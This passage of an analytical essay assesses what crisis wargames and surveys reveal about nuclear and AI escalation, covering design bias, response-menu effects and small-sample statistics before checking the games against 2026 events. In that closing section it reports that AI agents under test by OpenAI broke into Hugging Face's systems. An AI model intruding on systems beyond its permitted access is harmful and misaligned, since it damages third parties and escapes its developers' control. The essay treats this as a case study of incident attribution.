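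SIGNAL's players also differed from those in the nuclear command experiment. Some were online workers, and each played alone, with no colleague to object. A high-yield weapon permanently removed six hexagons from a map of invented countries, which is very different from killing a city's population. Even so, people playing for points in this competitive game also used nuclear weapons most of the time, so Payne's figure of 95 per cent for language models doesn't by itself show that the models are more warlike than people.

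Time pressure from an opportunity that is about to disappear, as in Cyber Surprise or the last round of Intelligence Rising, seems to explain escalation better than time pressure from a short meeting. A short meeting doesn't seem to be enough to cause escalation. The teams that lost a drone had only 30 minutes and recommended no strikes, while the officials in SIGMA II played over ten days and were planning attacks on China by the end.

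SIGNAL offers a partial test, because everyone knew which round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. When Reddie and Goldblum repeated their analysis without that round, the share of games with any nuclear use fell from 73 to 61 per cent among those with only high-yield nuclear weapons. So 39 per cent of these games had no nuclear use before the last round, and nuclear weapons were then used in about three in ten of those. If every game had run the full five rounds, the average for each earlier round would be about two in ten. Some games were shorter, which would raise that average, so any increase in the last round was modest. A fixed ending may therefore explain a little of the recklessness at the end of Intelligence Rising, but probably not most of it.

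The effect of who plays is harder to judge. In SIGNAL, none of the players' recorded traits (sex, age, education, politics, knowledge of nuclear issues and experience in national security) had a statistically significant relationship with whether a game went nuclear. But the odds of using nuclear weapons first were about 28 per cent lower for women and about 26 per cent lower for people who said they knew about nuclear issues, although the second result is weaker. In another analysis, players used high-yield weapons more in games with more national security professionals. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

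SIGNAL can't settle the question for cabinets, because people who work in national security haven't necessarily advised a president. The split between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists in the 1950s can't settle it either, because, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts, the two divisions also created the games.

### One question, asked in a wargame and a survey

The last suspected cause is the menu of actions. Reddie and Goldblum have unusually good evidence on this because they asked in two ways whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons have special effects, such as a small, precise explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Some strategists think such weapons help control escalation, and others fear that they make nuclear use seem more acceptable.

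In 209 of the SIGNAL games, the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had tailored ones. The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with the tailored weapons, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A separate group of 208 people took a survey in which they advised their country's leader through a rival's plan for a military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield nuclear weapons recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, against about 64 per cent of those who also had tailored ones. Reddie and Goldblum describe the second group as approximately three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, but that figure refers to the odds, and the probability only about doubled. The odds would be nearly four times as high using the coefficient in their table, 1.316, which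 fits the rest of the results better than the 1.136 in their text.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval for the wargame runs from odds about 0.67 times as high to 1.57 times as high, and the interval for the survey runs from about 2.1 to 6.6 times as high.

The survey form may explain much of the difference. People with only high-yield weapons had one nuclear option, people with tailored weapons had three, and everyone could tick as many responses as they liked. Suppose a person has a 33 per cent chance of ticking any given nuclear option and decides on each separately. With three options, the chance of ticking at least one is 1 − 0.67<sup>3</sup>, or about 70 per cent. That is slightly more than the survey found, with no change in the person's attitude to nuclear war. Real choices aren't independent,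 but the calculation shows how much a longer list can raise the chance of someone ticking a nuclear option.

The respondents' rankings support this explanation. When only each person's top recommendation counted, the shares were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Respondents with tailored weapons were also less likely to recommend high-yield ones (about 20 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those without), so some were replacing high-yield weapons with tailored ones.

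In SIGNAL, preparing a nuclear strike used up resources and a rival could retaliate, so players had reasons for restraint that the survey respondents lacked. This doesn't show that the wargame was more accurate, since the survey described recognisable crises while the wargame was closer to a board game. But it is a good reason to be wary of any result that depends on how many people chose a listed option. Teams in Lamparth and colleagues' and Schneider and colleagues' studies also had lists to choose from, with 14 and 16 responses respectively.

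### Levine, Schelling and the designers

Results that change with the response form raise the old question of whether a game is informative about the world or only about its designers. Robert Levine and Thomas Schelling disagreed about this in the 1960s, with Schelling defending crisis games and Levine sceptical of them. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), they and William Jones circulated a series of drafts on the technique's strengths and weaknesses through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

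That same year, the RAND memorandum *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on three of RAND's gaming experiments. It examined how the structure of a game affects decisions and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises. Its acknowledgements list Jones among those who led the work and Levine, the sceptic, among the players. The memorandum described the cost of the games as moderate, given the alternatives and the importance of the subject.

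A sceptic can object that designers choose the crisis, the roles, the briefings and the rules, and often decide which actions succeed. Designers who believe that AI will start an arms race can build a game in which it does, and the players will think they reached that conclusion themselves. Intelligence Rising is open to this objection because its rules reward racing.

The defence of wargames is that designers don't choose what the players do. An analyst working alone has to imagine both sides, so he will miss any option that doesn't occur to him. Another team can surprise him with one, as Taiwan's team surprised the Americans in the CNAS game.

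Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the result. A finding is harder to dismiss when it contradicts what the designers expected, because one that matches could have come from their assumptions. Bombing failed in SIGMA I even though Ford thought the game's assumptions favoured it, and League and Dawson were surprised when their first two games did not escalate. This test works only if designers write down what they expect before anyone plays, because it is easy to believe afterwards that a result was a surprise. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that one eccentric player caused the unexpected result.

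### Objections and replies

Players in a wargame risk nothing worse than embarrassment, which may make every team more willing to strike. The usual reply is that this would inflate the figures for both groups but might leave the gap between them roughly intact, so the groups can still be compared. That reasoning fails when the treatment works through fear. For example, a president whose own city might be destroyed could respond very differently from a player to a cyber weapon that will "probably" work.

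Comparing games with real crises would help, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible, too few for forecasters to calibrate their predictions. It also cites evidence that how likely decision-makers think nuclear escalation is affects how they behave. An unrealistic game could therefore do some harm if it convinces officials that war is almost unavoidable.

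League and Dawson raise a different problem, that games pressure players to act when real life would not. Designers can reduce the pressure by letting teams pass and moving the story forward by weeks when they do. They can't remove it entirely, so the speed of escalation in any game, not only SIGMA II, deserves less trust than its direction.

A game's purpose also affects how much violence it contains. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (2017) points out that a crisis-response game doesn't necessarily explore how a crisis could escalate, and a geopolitical game may actively avoid military conflict. CNAS's players, for example, were competing over an industry for four years. Some of the variation in the table's escalation column may therefore reflect what each game's designers wanted to study.

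In most of these games, Americans or Europeans played China, or no one did. This matters little when a ministry wants to learn what its own officials expect from Beijing. Americans can also read an adversary's incentives correctly, as the Pentagon official who played Ho Chi Minh did when his team carried on despite the bombing. The main weakness is in estimating amounts, such as how much damage Beijing would accept or how many drones it would lose before retaliating. Unofficial games with Chinese participants, which CSIS recommends, would be better evidence, though a professor from Beijing might still choose differently from the Politburo.

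Designers and sponsors may also get the answer they hoped for without anyone cheating. An organisation that pays for a game about AI crises will probably hear that such crises are serious. The best protection is openness. Reddie and Goldblum published their data and analysis code, and SIGNAL's fixed rules prevent an umpire from steering the story. Free-form games can't eliminate the umpire's discretion, but their organisers could publish every ruling and let a rival institute run the same scenario with its own control team.

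### The arithmetic of few runs

Most of the games in the table ran only a few times, or once. Suppose something never happens in *n* independent runs. The highest true rate still compatible with this, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the rate *r* at which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Runs in which the event never happened | Highest true rate still plausible |
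|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 43 | 7% |

If none of the four Robot Insurgency groups had recommended a military strike, for example, the true rate could still be slightly more than half. Likewise, all four groups wanted a back channel, but that is compatible with only 47 per cent of such groups wanting one.

The formula gives a much lower upper limit, 7 per cent, for the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but it assumes that the runs are independent, which the facilitators' shared recollections make doubtful. If the games carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the limit rises to 18 per cent. The claim that no team ever delayed deployment for safety reasons applies only to games in which a team was ready to deploy.

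Researchers have long known about the problem. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, described a crisis game that RAND designed to be rerun with key variables changed, and a system for recording play for later analysis. More than three decades later, League and Dawson complain that most of the self-described "analytic" (that is, experimental) wargames they have reviewed still haven't adequately quantified significance, accounted for errors and biases, or included enough control runs.

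The criticism is fair for much of the field, including the CSIS and Stanford experiments, but less so for the nuclear command experiment, which had a control group and more than a hundred teams. It hardly applies to RAND's Day After exercises, because RAND's researchers mostly present them as a way to find problems, and one run can be enough for that.

League and Dawson accept that designers have limited money and players. They think a full set of controlled experiments would be too large for even a well-funded game with human players, which is partly why they want to use AI players. Reddie and Goldblum got large numbers another way, but sacrificed detail. They collected 425 games of SIGNAL by having individuals play in a browser, with nuclear war reduced to cards and hexagons.

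### Checking the games against 2026

Several events of 2026 can be roughly compared with parts of the games. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

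In Robot Insurgency, investigators needed about a week to establish that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and that timing now looks reasonable. The real case was easier in one important way, because the company that traced the attack had access to its own agents' records. A government investigating an attack that seemed to come from a foreign laboratory would have to ask the laboratory for its records and decide whether to believe them. Cyber Surprise, in which players never found out who was responsible, may be closer to that situation.

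RAND's players also wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a channel for AI emergencies in advance, and in late September the two governments agreed to do so. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council called it one for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed on a regular dialogue, which would next meet by November.

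By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would staff each end. It also quotes a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. After Trump and Xi then met in China, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It isn't clear whether the incident line is staffed yet.

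The agreement followed the Hugging Face attack by about two months, which fits the hypothesis from RAND's exercises that officials will cooperate with China once the danger is visible. But this is only one case, trade talks were under way at the same time, and there is no evidence that the games influenced the agreement. The channel still has gaps of the kind that games have been good at exposing, as they did with the Singapore Agreement.

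The third event is the most alarming and the least certain. Biddle (2026), in The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, describes how American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. His account draws on CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which first reported the incident. An analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and open-source information about the ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

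Nobody has independently confirmed this. The other accounts repeat CNN's, which relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN's questions. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, one source called the report "entirely false", but CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond the evidence. Boarding a ship could have started a crisis, but a nuclear war would have required many further decisions.

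If the account is accurate, it supports Rautenbach's concern that the harm from AI will come from shaping what leaders see. The analyst had used AI a second time to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, so the people preparing the operation had little reason to suspect it. Every group in the Hoover game insisted on a human order before an AI system could fire, but here humans made every decision and the false finding still went undetected until one of them checked the source. A game can't reproduce this mistake if players know which of their reports came from a chatbot. Organisers would have to place the false report among ordinary ones and see whether anyone asked where it came from.
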